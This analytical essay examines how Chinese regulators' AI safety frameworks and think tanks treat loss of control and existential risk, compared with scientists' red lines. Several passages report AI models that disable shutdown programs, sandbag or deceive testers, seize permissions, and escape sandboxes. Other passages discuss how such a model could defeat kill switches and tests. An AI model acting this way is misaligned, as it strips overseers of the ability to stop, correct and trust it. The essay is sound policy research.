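The chapter on governance has a more promising idea, that AI systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity should have to be registered and have safety protection from design through maintenance. The Beijing signatories had asked for something very similar, and they too gave no figure for the threshold. TC260 did not link registration to loss of control.

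The drafters were more specific about misuse. They warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They asked developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training, and wanted better ways to trace the end use of AI systems. Engineers could start work on either request right away, but not on the request for emergency measures, which the drafters left unspecified.

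### A sudden leap in version 2.0

The September 2025 framework kept the sequence of resources, replication and power, but added an earlier step in which AI might undergo a sudden "leap" in intelligence, much larger than anyone expected, and only then begin to act for itself.

The addition makes the danger harder to manage. Regulators who test models at intervals assume that a model's abilities will not change enormously between tests. If the abilities do change that much, the last test result no longer describes the model accurately.

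TC260 also added a fifth principle to the four in version 1.0, "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (Reuters' translation). Loss of control, which had been at the end of the list of risks, was now part of the Framework's opening statement of purpose.

A new appendix on trustworthy AI went into more detail. According to Sheehan and Singer, its first item was a human control system at critical stages, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For "extreme situations" the drafters suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control". As the names imply, a circuit breaker would halt a system automatically when it passes some limit, and one-click control would let a person stop it with a single command. Geopolitechs, which calls such measures kill switches, also lists a way for developers to restore an earlier version of a model, among more than thirty instructions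 covering the stages of a system's life.

These are real countermeasures, and 1.0 had nothing like them, but the framework only names them. A company building a circuit breaker would need to know what it should measure (such as attempts to copy files or unexplained use of computing power), at what level it should trip, and who may reset it. A kill switch also works only if the operator can still reach the machine and the machine has not interfered with the switch. The next version discussed models that did interfere.

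Framework 2.0 warned of a "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which extremists might obtain through AI systems that search for documents before they answer. In this third use of the phrase, the machine does what its user asks and society loses control of information. A count of mentions of "loss of control" in Chinese documents will therefore combine several quite different fears.

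### The commentary on the regulator's website

The CAC's website later carried an expert commentary on 2.0 that explained the purpose of the fifth principle more plainly. The Straits Times reports that the commentator interpreted the principle as a guard against loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development, and wrote of a possible "AI breaking loose".

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, went further in his own explainer, writing that the new version had brought "the existential risks that AI might bring" into policy (Sheehan and Singer's translation). His examples were AI that helps to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. An attack with such weapons would be catastrophic but might well leave most of humanity alive, so Hong was using "existential" more loosely than AI safety researchers usually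 do. Reuters did not say who wrote the commentary on the CAC's site. It may also have been Hong, in which case the two pieces are not independent opinions.

The commentary is an expert interpretation, which guides readers but does not bind the regulator that publishes it. But the CAC is the country's chief censor of online content as well as its main AI regulator, and its editors are unlikely to have left an interpretation on their own site if they thought it embarrassing or wrong. The commentary is therefore good evidence that by late 2025 official policy could acceptably be read as linking AI to human survival, though it does not show whether senior CAC officials believed in the danger.

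### What is new in version 3.0

The 2026 edition runs to about 130 pages, including the English translation. It opens with the previous year's progress, saying that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks and has brought "disruptive" and global risks. It adds that automated cyberattacks are changing the balance between attackers and defenders, and that dangers that used to stay in cyberspace are spreading into the physical world.

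On the longer term, the preface says that AI is already starting to speed up its own development, as models learn by themselves and improve themselves recursively (自我递归提升). It raises the question of whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what people can foresee and control. Zheng Nanning, the Politburo's lecturer on AI, had used very similar words in the summer of 2025.

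The first version put uncontrollable AI in the future, but 3.0 describes the process that might lead to it as "already" (已) under way. It says the question deserves "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕), which commits nobody to any action, whereas the first of the Beijing red lines would forbid such self-improvement without human approval.

In the chapter on principles in 1.0, TC260 promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Version 3.0 adds a fourth item, risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). Chinese writers also use *shengcun*, the word for survival, in *shengcun fengxian*, existential risk. The word can also mean subsistence, and Chinese diplomats often pair it with development when they talk about human rights. That reading does not fit well here, because the list in 3.0 moves from the individual to the nation and then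 to humanity. The drafters most likely meant the survival of the species, or something close to it.

The other change is a promise to study shared guidelines for dealing with "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险) from AI. China had accepted the word "catastrophic" in the Bletchley Declaration, but here it appears in a Chinese document released at a Chinese event. The drafters promise only to study the guidelines and set no date for finishing them. The same paragraph makes AI innovation the "first priority".

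Preventing loss of control remains the fifth principle. It now starts with a specific target, the behaviour of AI agents, which the drafters call a "prominent" risk. The rest, including monitoring, early warning and emergency response, closely follows Xi's Shanghai speech of two months earlier, which MIRI quotes in English.

### Models that resist shutdown and hide what they can do

The biggest change in 3.0 is a new entry in the list of inherent risks, "behaviour departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期). To complete a task, a model may break rules, take permissions and outside resources it was not given, and get around safeguards. It may also deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse its user's instructions.

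Version 1.0 presented acquiring resources as the first step in a speculative scenario about self-aware machines. Two years later, TC260 lists it as a technical defect alongside invented facts and describes it without reference to consciousness. Escape from human control remains a derivative risk, at the far end of the scale, but TC260 now also treats resource acquisition as a nearer danger that engineers can look for in today's models.

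They support the new entry with a box of cases from industry reports:

- Some models received an order to shut down and carried on with their task, after changing or disabling the shutdown program.
- Others recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a more favourable result.
- Some exploited flaws in their test environment to break out of isolation and enter real outside systems, all to raise their scores.

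The last case closely resembles an incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times mentions a similar case involving a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which got around a British government sandbox in August. TC260 did not name either company or either country. It chose not to present the problem as an American one, though the minister of state security had done so with advanced American models the day before.

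The box is limited as evidence because the drafters relied on reports by others and described no tests of their own. They also wrote of "individual" models (个别模型), which makes the behaviour sound rare. Still, they concluded from it that as models become more autonomous, people may find it harder to control them, interrupt them and trust the results of safety tests. Yao also worried in 2025 about trusting those results.

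A second box covers the risk that an agent with a legitimate task breaks the rules, decides by itself to attack a system and carries out the attack. In the worst case, this could cause a large incident without warning. According to the box, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated attacks with many steps and broken the limits of their test environments. Version 1.0 covered only attacks by people using AI as a tool.

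They also acknowledge the limits of safeguards. A model may not absorb its safety rules in training. Only the developer designs a closed model's protections, and outsiders can hardly check them. Users can weaken or remove an open model's protections, and nobody can repair every copy at once. The problem with open models applies to much of China's own industry, since its leading developers release many of their models openly.

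### The Framework beside the Beijing red lines

By 2026 every one of the five red lines from the scientists' Beijing meeting had a counterpart in the Framework.

| Red line, March 2024 | Closest danger in the Framework | Where TC260 describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | AI that copies itself; AI that improves itself recursively | Copying in 1.0 and 2.0, self-improvement in 3.0 |
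| Power seeking | AI that seeks external power; models that take permissions and resources without authorisation | The first in 1.0 and 2.0, the second in 3.0 |
| Assisting weapon development | Non-experts or extremists who learn from AI how to make weapons of mass destruction | 1.0 and 2.0 |
| Cyberattacks | Agents that begin and complete an attack by themselves | 3.0 |
| Deception | Models that deceive testers and hide their abilities | 3.0 |

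The match shows that the drafters and the scientists no longer disagree much about what could go wrong. The drafters may not have borrowed from the scientists, because researchers in several countries describe the same dangers. The two groups differ over how to respond. The Beijing signatories wanted governments to make sure that no system ever crosses the lines, while TC260 wants regulators and companies to grade each risk and choose measures to suit the grade.

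The grading may miss some of the most dangerous systems. Since version 2.0, the framework has graded systems by how intelligent they are, what people use them for and how widely people use them. A very capable model still in the laboratory has no users or application, so it could receive a low grade on the last two factors even if it had begun to deceive its developers. The Beijing text would count that deception as crossing a line.

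### How specific the measures in 3.0 are

In the Chinese text of 3.0, the countermeasures for all derivative risks, from lost jobs to AI beyond human control, take up about one page, while an appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up nine. As a rough measure of effort, these page counts suggest that the drafters gave far less practical attention to AI beyond human control, the danger nearest to extinction, than to the everyday control of agents. The CAC had already issued joint guidelines on agents in May 2026.

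Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes three layers of checks in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (央广网, the website of China National Radio, 2026). Companies would assess their own systems, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would carry out spot checks. Testers would keep changing the content and setting of the tests as the technology develops. This plan is more concrete than the emergency measures of 1.0, and the outside verification resembles the independent audits that the IDAIS scientists have wanted since 2023. But Li does not mention a level of ability at which a developer would have to stop training or delay a release, which was central to the Venice proposal.

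Outside checks also remain partly optional. According to The Straits Times, Chinese standards allow developers to commission a third-party assessment. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, admitted in the same broadcast report that China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safety guardrails. The last gap is the most relevant to loss of control, because testers who cannot yet routinely measure whether a model's guardrails hold against an ordinary user are a long way from measuring whether the model would resist being switched off.

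In the principles, the drafters also support "sandbox" regulation, a legal arrangement that gives companies room to try out new products and correct their mistakes under supervision. This is mainly a way to encourage innovation, and a company could take part without isolating its models. In the boxes on dangerous behaviour, "sandbox" instead means a sealed environment that keeps a model away from real systems.

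A harder problem is that the plan depends on tests, which some of the models in the drafters' first box could recognise. Li's changing tests would make them more difficult to recognise, since a model could not rely on a familiar format, but would not rule it out. The Venice signatories had tried to address this problem by requiring a safety case before training continues. Under TC260's approach, a developer can still pass by showing good test results, which a deceptive model would produce.

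## The view that officials fear the same danger and use other words

The cyberspace regulator's technical committee, TC260, now describes, much as the scientists do, AI models that copy themselves, seek power and deceive their testers. Officials and scientists may therefore differ mostly in vocabulary. On this view, officials also fear an AI that nobody can stop, but they use administrative terms such as "loss of control", "public safety" or "new types of risk".

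The best argument for this view is that regulators can act only on the causes of a disaster, such as loss of control, and don't have to name the outcome. An aviation authority can order airlines to check wings for metal fatigue without adding that passengers will die if a wing breaks. If Chinese officials get developers to build reliable off switches, it may matter little that they never mention extinction.

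### Who makes the argument

Sheehan (2024) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, makes the most careful case for this view. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, he found "mounting evidence that China does indeed share these concerns" about catastrophic risk. He traced a plausible route for these concerns to spread from scientists to officials. Leading scientists took up the subject from about 2020, academics like them advise the government, and official texts then began to mention human control and AI safety.

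Sheehan also reported evidence that didn't fit. After the Party's July 2024 decision on AI safety, an official explainer listed risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, none of which involves a runaway machine. A later *People's Daily* article came much closer to the scientists' position, calling for "frontier safety technology" and controllable large models. An October 2024 Carnegie Endowment commentary concluded more firmly that the Party leadership was "aware of potentially catastrophic AI risks". It cited, among other evidence, a study guide to the July decision, edited by Xi and three top advisers, that stressed taking AI safety seriously.

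Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, has taken the case to a wider public. His *Time* article *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S* (2025) disputes the argument that Americans needn't bother with AI safety because China doesn't. In the extract reprinted in Concordia AI's *Op-Ed*, he says this "flawed logic" helps excuse a reckless race. In 2024, Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng gave an interview to the Carnegie Council, which is separate from the Carnegie Endowment. The introduction to the interview, *The State of AI Safety in China*, describes the Chinese government as "well-aware of the risks AI poses", but those risks could include fraud and unemployment as well as catastrophe.

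Some Chinese scholars also see views converging. A September 2026 article from Tsinghua CISS finds "a similar consensus" emerging in China on preparing for AGI, and cites public remarks by the chief executive of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai. But company leaders who discuss AGI and responsible deployment aren't necessarily worried about extinction, and they don't speak for the state.

The July 2026 version of MIRI's memo, a list of quotations, introduced Xi's Shanghai speech by saying that he had "warned that AI could escape human control". By October, MIRI had removed those words and kept only the quotation. The later version is more accurate, because Xi asked for measures against loss of control but did not describe an escape. In the October list, only scientists and scholars use the words "extinction" or "existential", and no official does.

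The best piece of evidence appeared after the memo, in mid-November 2026, when an article in the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Zeng and Gao Wen had described much the same danger years earlier. According to a post by jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that the article doesn't call for a slowdown, and that some may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

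### What the authors stand to gain

All these authors have professional reasons to want the view to be true. Scott Singer, who wrote Carnegie's 2025 analysis with Sheehan, convenes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, which are more useful if both sides fear the same things.

SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a short biography, describes Concordia AI as a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. It launched a new version of its risk-monitoring platform at the World AI Conference in July 2026 and ran its own safety forum there. An organisation that depends on such access has little to gain from telling foreigners that the Chinese government is careless.

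MIRI has the most direct interest in this view. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues there propose an international agreement to halt dangerous advances in AI, under a coalition led by the United States and China. The plan would make little sense if Beijing were indifferent to the danger.

None of this makes the quotations false, and Sheehan and Concordia have themselves published much of the evidence against the view.

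### The five red lines beside official sentences

The red lines that scientists drew up in Beijing in March 2024 are a fair test of this view, because each is a short rule about a specific danger. Officials might recognise a danger without accepting the rule, so the table below marks the two separately.

Most of the official wording comes from TC260. Its frameworks are not binding, but state media treat them as more than a committee's own views. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, wrote that "the Chinese government has drafted" version 2.0. Two entries come from TC260's 2024 security requirements for generative AI, which Wasil and Durgin (2024) quote in English in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*.

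| Red line | Nearest official wording | Same danger? | Same rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying or self-improvement without human approval and assistance | Providers must "treat with caution" models that can "self-replicate, or self-modify" (2024 requirements) | Full match | None |
| No undue increase in power and influence | AI may start "seeking for external power" (Framework 1.0); AI should be "always under human control" (Xi, 2026) | Full match | Partial match |
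| No substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction | Developers should "ensure exclusion of sensitive data" about such weapons from training (Framework 1.0) | Partial match | Partial match |
| No autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious harm | An agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack a system (Framework 3.0, in paraphrase) | Full match | None |
| No consistent deception of designers or regulators about the other four | Providers must treat with caution models with "the ability to deceive humans" (2024 requirements) | Full match | None |

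Officials describe four of the five dangers fully and the other in part, but they don't adopt any of the five rules in full.

TC260 and the scientists come closest on weapons. Engineers can follow TC260's instruction to remove weapons data from training sets, and inspectors can check that they have. But the instruction regulates what goes into a model, while the scientists wanted to limit what the model can do. Even if a developer followed it exactly, a model that had never seen a weapons manual might still work out how to make a nerve agent from ordinary chemistry. TC260's warning is also about "non-experts", whereas the scientists' red line covers anyone, including specialists and governments.

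Xi's statement that AI must "always" be under human control is as absolute as anything in the red lines, since it means no system may ever escape that control. But Xi was describing a general condition, while the scientists' red line on power seeking describes an act. An agent that gives itself administrator rights may still be under human control in the sense that somebody can switch it off, so it might cross the red line and still satisfy Xi's principle.

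### From "must never" to "needs attention"

The difference in wording matters most for self-improvement. The IDAIS statement says that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself" without human approval and assistance. TC260's preface to Framework 3.0 says only that whether self-accelerating AI will outrun human control "needs attention and vigilance" (需要予以关注和警惕). The official English version uses "demands", which is a little stronger than the Chinese.

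A developer might discover that its model has been rewriting its own training code without approval. Under the red line, the model shouldn't have been able to do this, and the developer would have to show convincingly that it could not happen again. Under TC260's sentence, the developer could assign two engineers to watch the logs and continue training, because that would count as vigilance. In Chinese, the sentence has no grammatical subject, so it is unclear whether the drafters wanted vigilance from developers, regulators or everyone.

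Those who think officials share the scientists' fear can reasonably reply that officials may choose the softer verb because current testing is limited, rather than because they are less afraid. Scientists can endorse a ban without having to enforce it, but a regulator who writes "must never" needs a way to detect violations. This explanation is convincing for deception, which nobody can reliably detect. It is weaker for self-improvement, because no new science is needed to require that a named engineer approve any change a model makes to its own training code.

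### The words for existential risk

Gittings (2025), in *Existential Risk*, found that Chinese writers use *shengcun fengxian*, the usual term for existential risk, mostly when translating or summarizing foreign research, which they do infrequently. His examples include a long 2022 review of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book about existential risk, and coverage of the Doomsday Clock, an annual estimate by American scientists of how close the world is to catastrophe. Both words in the term are ordinary, but together they may sound foreign, so a drafter of Party documents could share the concern and still avoid the phrase.

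Readers who search English translations for "existential" may credit Chinese officials with a word that the translators supplied. The official translation of a 2023 State Council paper on a "global community of shared future" says that whether civilisation can survive the crises facing the planet "has become an existential issue that must be squarely faced". Gittings points out that the Chinese adjective is *xianshi* (现实), which means "actual" or "realistic".

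The State Council did ask in the paper whether human civilisation can survive, though the crises Gittings cites from it are nuclear war, climate change and the Covid-19 pandemic, not AI. The paper still shows that by 2023 Chinese officials had plain words for threats to human survival and were willing to publish them. So a lack of vocabulary can't explain why they left such threats out of their AI plans.

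Gittings also found that later Chinese commentaries rarely took up the paper's grim opening and mostly returned to familiar themes, such as opposition to hegemonic power. Strong language in a preface can have little effect on what officials write next, which is a reason for caution about the preface to Framework 3.0. Gittings counts AI among the existential risks that China increasingly takes seriously, but he supports this by quoting a sentence from Sheehan's 2024 article, so his claim about AI isn't independent evidence.

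The nearest phrase in official use is "human survival and development". China Daily reports that Hong Yanqing, the professor who had written of "existential risks" in Framework 2.0, said in a commentary that the Framework's new principle must guard against runaway risks that could threaten both. His commentary matches the one on the regulator's website so closely that he probably wrote that one too. In 2026 TC260 added the phrase to the Framework.

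The phrase fits existential risk fairly well, since "survival" covers extinction and "development" could cover lasting damage to humanity's prospects. But it also covers damage that isn't permanent. A cyberattack that shut down power grids for a year would threaten many people's survival and every country's development, but humanity could rebuild. An official can therefore speak of risks to human survival and development without having extinction in mind.

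### A search for statements on extreme risk

Wasil and Durgin studied how experts and officials in China and the United States describe the most extreme dangers from AI. They first searched for 通用人工智能, the most common Chinese term for AGI, and found other keywords in the results, including 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). They gave priority to statements by government officials and by senior academics who advise them. They used existing English translations where they could find them, and Durgin translated the rest. They followed a similar procedure for American sources, concentrating on policymakers and testimony to Congress.

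They concluded that experts in both countries worry about AGI, intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control. But they attributed concern about existential risk in China to an "influential minority" of scholars.

Four of the study's seven Chinese quotations on safety and security come from scientists, and the other three come from a single TC260 document. One of the scientists, Fang Binxing, who directs a national laboratory for network security, warned in 2020 that AI systems defending their own "right to survive" might fight human beings. One of the TC260 quotations is the warning about models that deceive, copy or modify themselves. The other two are about censorship, and tell providers to suspend users who keep entering illegal content and to guard against text that violates "core socialist values".

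US Representative Don Beyer spoke of "the end of humanity", and none of the Chinese officials quoted went that far. But the comparison is uneven, because a member of Congress can speak for himself, while TC260 issues its requirements as an institution.

Wasil and Durgin acknowledged that their selection was subjective and not meant to be comprehensive, and that they couldn't see private discussions. They looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security, so an official who thought the idea absurd would not have appeared in the results. The study therefore shows that the concern existed in China by 2024, but not how common it was.

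Gittings's finding reveals another weakness in searching for the imported term for existential risk. If officials avoid the term, the search will mostly find scholars who read foreign research and miss the officials the vocabulary view describes, who express the same fear in other words.

### Why quotations can't show priority

MIRI's memo *Promising Signals* collects encouraging evidence, as its title suggests. Discouraging evidence from the same period could fill another memo, starting with the State Council's targets for spreading AI through the economy.

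Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank recognised the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. MIRI also quotes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning about a "gray rhino", but Ding wanted safety so that development could go faster. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that in the same speech he compared safety to the brakes on a car, which a driver needs before stepping on the accelerator.

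China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (Alex Colville, 2025) is the most direct attack on the Carnegie researchers. It argues that they were seeing an "imagined convergence", because Chinese standards use "AI safety" primarily to mean political security. Standards issued in March 2025 list 31 risks, beginning with violations of core socialist values. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as undermining national unity.

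Colville's evidence is a good reason not to treat every Chinese promise of "AI safety" as a promise to prevent catastrophe. But a government can censor chatbots and also worry about losing control of them. The evidence is weaker against Sheehan and Singer's later work, because they agree that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules. They base their case on specific passages about weapons and human control, most of which TC260 published after Colville wrote in July 2025.

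### What officials might be afraid of losing

"Loss of control" often refers to a faulty product. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a standards report on AI agents that mostly covers data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. The report also recommends limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia takes as a sign of "some concern" about losing human control.

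Officials may also fear that the Party will lose control. Sheehan and Singer list among the Party's fears that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". But the Party could lose control of a model that humans still control. For example, an open-weight model that obeys its users perfectly could help them publish what the censors forbid. Yao and Zeng fear something different, a system that no government or user can stop.

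Concordia and Sheehan disagree even about the oldest official slogan, that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* says the slogan's repetition in a 2025 essay "suggests concern about loss of control of AI". Sheehan reads its earlier uses as being about national security, which is the safer interpretation because leaders were using the slogan years before they mentioned runaway systems. The slogan may have acquired a new meaning since then, but its repetition doesn't show that it has.

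Some people who worked on Framework 2.0 may not have settled on a meaning either. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation published in May 2026, Sheehan recalled asking people involved what the new passages on misuse and loss of control reflected. They told him that the subject was on the agenda, but "we don't know what we think about it". Sheehan concluded that the government had begun to consider AI safety but had not made up its mind. This account is second-hand and predates Xi's Shanghai speech, Framework 3.0 and the *Qiushi* article. But it is a serious problem for the vocabulary view, because it suggests that officials may write about a danger before deciding how much to fear it.

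In September 2026 The Straits Times wrote that Chinese policymakers had been "preparing for some of the same risks" that worried researchers at Anthropic. The Singaporean news channel CNA carried the same report, but its summary said those policymakers largely see AI as "a powerful but governable technology". An official who believes this could accept every danger on the scientists' list and still expect the state to cope.

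## The view that officials think the danger remote and put growth and stability first

In November 2025 CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, ranked the risk of losing control of a human-level AI below the risk of chatbots leaking data. It rated the possible harm from losing control as very high, but ranked the risk low because it thought the danger unlikely to arrive soon. CAICT used the words "loss of control", so a difference in vocabulary can't explain the low rank.

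Many officials may reason in the same way. They could understand the scientists and still disagree with them about how likely extinction is and how soon it could happen. For officials who see AI as powerful but governable, extinction is too unlikely or distant to plan for, while growth, jobs and public order need attention every day.

### How CAICT ranked the risks

CAICT judged each risk by how severe the harm would be, how likely it was, and its technological maturity (roughly, how far the technology that would cause the harm has developed). The table follows Concordia AI's summary of the 58-page report.

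| Priority | Severity | Likelihood | Technological maturity | CAICT's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Already present in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Relatively low | High | High | Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries |
| Medium to low | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI |
| Low | Limited, or not yet physical | Not stated | Proof of concept | AI applications in emerging fields |

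CAICT did not dismiss loss of control. It recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation as AI becomes more capable.

But the method marks down future dangers twice, because a technology that doesn't exist yet scores low on both maturity and near-term likelihood. Only severity can then raise the risk's ranking, and loss of control ranked no higher than medium to low despite its very high severity.

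People who worry about extinction usually multiply an event's probability by the number of deaths it would cause instead. If an event would kill all 1.4 billion people in China, a one-in-a-thousand chance of it means 1.4 million expected deaths, more than any data leak could cause. CAICT's experts could answer that nobody knows whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion. At one in a billion, the expected loss is 1.4 deaths, and a ministry would save more lives by improving road safety.

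Timing is a harder problem for CAICT's position. If Zeng is right that making superintelligence safe might take decades, the work has to start long before the danger becomes likely, so "low near-term likelihood" is a poor reason to put it off.

CAICT's experts knew the scientists' evidence. Their 2026 study of AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, published two months after the ranking, cites the IDAIS statements from Venice and Shanghai and the call to prohibit superintelligence. It also describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests. Yet it opens by describing a worldwide shift of attention from "macro" risks to those that hold back industry, and it takes the same perspective. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the study's four authors have ties to CAICT, an industry alliance, and the ministries of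 industry and public security, so this outlook isn't confined to one think tank.

The January study also acknowledges that companies using AI can hardly calculate the probability of events such as the use of AI in biological or chemical weapons. This is awkward for CAICT's ranking, which uses likelihood as one of its three variables. The probability of losing control of an AGI must be at least as hard to calculate.

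CAICT has a central role in China's AI standards, evaluations and company safety commitments, so its ranking is good evidence of how experts close to the industry ministry think, but it is not a government decision. A ministry responsible for industrial growth also has reason to focus on risks that companies can fix.

### Speech first, then growth

Regulators' actions since 2021 fit the same order of priorities. In ChinaTalk's May 2026 conversation, Sheehan described a sequence he called "control, harness, govern", which he also sees in China's earlier treatment of the internet. The authorities first control a technology's effects on speech and politics. Once they feel secure, they push it into the economy, and later they deal with the wider social effects.

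For AI, Sheehan dated the control phase to 2021–2023, when regulators dealt first with recommendation algorithms, then deepfakes, then generative AI. The "AI Plus" policy of 2025 belongs to the harnessing phase. By May 2026 the governing phase had just begun, with rules on humanlike AI that address addiction and effects on minors.

The 2023 rules on generative AI show that regulators most feared its influence on the public. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that providers must register a model and pass a security assessment if it can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The requirement does not depend on how dangerous the model's abilities are, so a laboratory that trained a model able to break into power grids, but offered it to nobody outside the company, would not have to register it under these rules.

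The 31 categories of risk in the 2025 national standard cover discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability as well as political content. They evidently do not cover catastrophe, since Zhang and colleagues recommend adding tests for it. TC260's 2024 requirements had at least mentioned models that copy themselves, so the standard-writers seem to have become less ambitious on this point.

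Priorities for new standards in 2026 were closer to the scientists' concerns, but not by much. The newsletter AI Safety in China lists six that TC260 published in April:

- grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- humanlike interactive services
- agent safety
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information

None of them names loss of control, although work on agents and guardrails could help prevent it. A few days earlier, Zhou Bowen, who chairs the working group on AI safety standards, had called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". After the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, Asia Society still found regulators focused mainly on information security and political content, and judged that proposals about loss of control were "unlikely to gain traction" with them.

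Zhang and colleagues see one important exception in the national emergency plan, which in February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for monitoring and prevention. They infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. However, the list also includes network data security, so being on it doesn't show that officials expect a catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues also set the threshold for an AI catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which is far short of extinction.

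Officials can act fast when they see an immediate risk. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Central regulators quickly restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises, citing data security. China's computer emergency response centre warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or production data. An agent that did this would be acting against its user's wishes, which is a small case of what Yao fears, but officials treated the problem as a fault in office software.

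Even in Framework 3.0, TC260 calls innovation the "first task" (第一要务), but in the same sentence it gives development and safety equal weight and calls preventing risk the "starting point and end point" (出发点和落脚点) of the work. Officials could quote different halves of that sentence to justify either slowing a project down or speeding it up.

### The economic case for development first

The case for growth starts with benefits that officials can already measure. CAICT estimates that China's core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告* (2026), a report on the industry's development, describes AI as cutting costs and raising output on farms, speeding up factory modernisation and creating new kinds of services.

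China's ageing population strengthens the argument. The population has been shrinking since 2022, and fewer workers will have to support more pensioners. Machines that can do workers' jobs are therefore worth more to China than to a country with a growing workforce.

Officials also expect adoption to improve the technology itself. In its January study of safety governance, CAICT called this a "flywheel" (飞轮), in which innovation leads to new applications, which lead to further innovation. A long pause would stop the flywheel, and the delay would immediately hurt farmers, factory owners and patients. A responsible government could reasonably decide that this harm outweighs the benefit of reducing, by an unknown amount, a risk that might never have materialised.

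On this view, officials value safety mostly as a means to growth, as in the "AI Plus" policy. CAICT complained that data leaks, bias, invented facts and emotional dependence on chatbots had become a serious obstacle to enjoying the benefits of AI. A remote chance of extinction does not deter customers, so a regulator who values safety for the sake of adoption has little reason to address it.

The economic argument supports spreading today's AI through farms, factories and hospitals, but not necessarily building a superintelligence. The prohibition that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin endorsed would leave nearly all of the "AI Plus" policy untouched, so a government could pursue its adoption targets while prohibiting superintelligence. A wish for growth therefore can't by itself explain the silence about extinction. Officials must also believe either that the danger is remote or that the most advanced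 systems are essential to growth.

### Stability as a reason for control

Concern for stability can pull against growth. Sheehan noticed that Framework 2.0 treated unemployment much more seriously than the first version, which had mentioned it only vaguely. As he recalled, the new passage warned that labour would lose value relative to capital and that social disruption would follow. Officials can fear mass unemployment, a familiar political danger, whether or not they take superintelligence seriously.

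Hengesbaugh argues in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* that a ruling party that puts stability first should also dislike AI systems it cannot control. He doubts that the Party would forgive Chinese developers whose agents escaped a sandbox and broke into a government agency. On this reasoning, concern for stability gives officials a motive to prevent loss of control even if they never think about extinction.

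Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official for China policy, said in the ChinaTalk conversation that he could think of no regime more given to planning for catastrophic worst cases than the Party under Xi. CAICT's discounting of unlikely events seems a little inconsistent with that habit, since officials who prepare for remote political threats could also prepare for technical ones.

Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains Party officials, complains in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) that existing research treats AI as an ordinary social risk and neglects its effects on the future. Weng proposes planning for an AI "Chernobyl", with safety thresholds, worst-case scenarios and back-up systems. The complaint supports the view that Chinese experts have mostly treated AI as an everyday risk, though a student's article doesn't show what the leadership thinks.

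### Whether the state keeps gloomy forecasts from the public

Officials may also stay silent because dire warnings would sit badly with the government's promise of a confident future. Gittings raised this possibility when he asked how far the Chinese state would share "a rather gloomy prognosis" with its people. He looked through the 2024 issues of six leading Chinese foreign-affairs journals and found only a few articles on the threats to civilisation that the State Council had described in 2023. However, those journals are for specialists, and his research is mainly about climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

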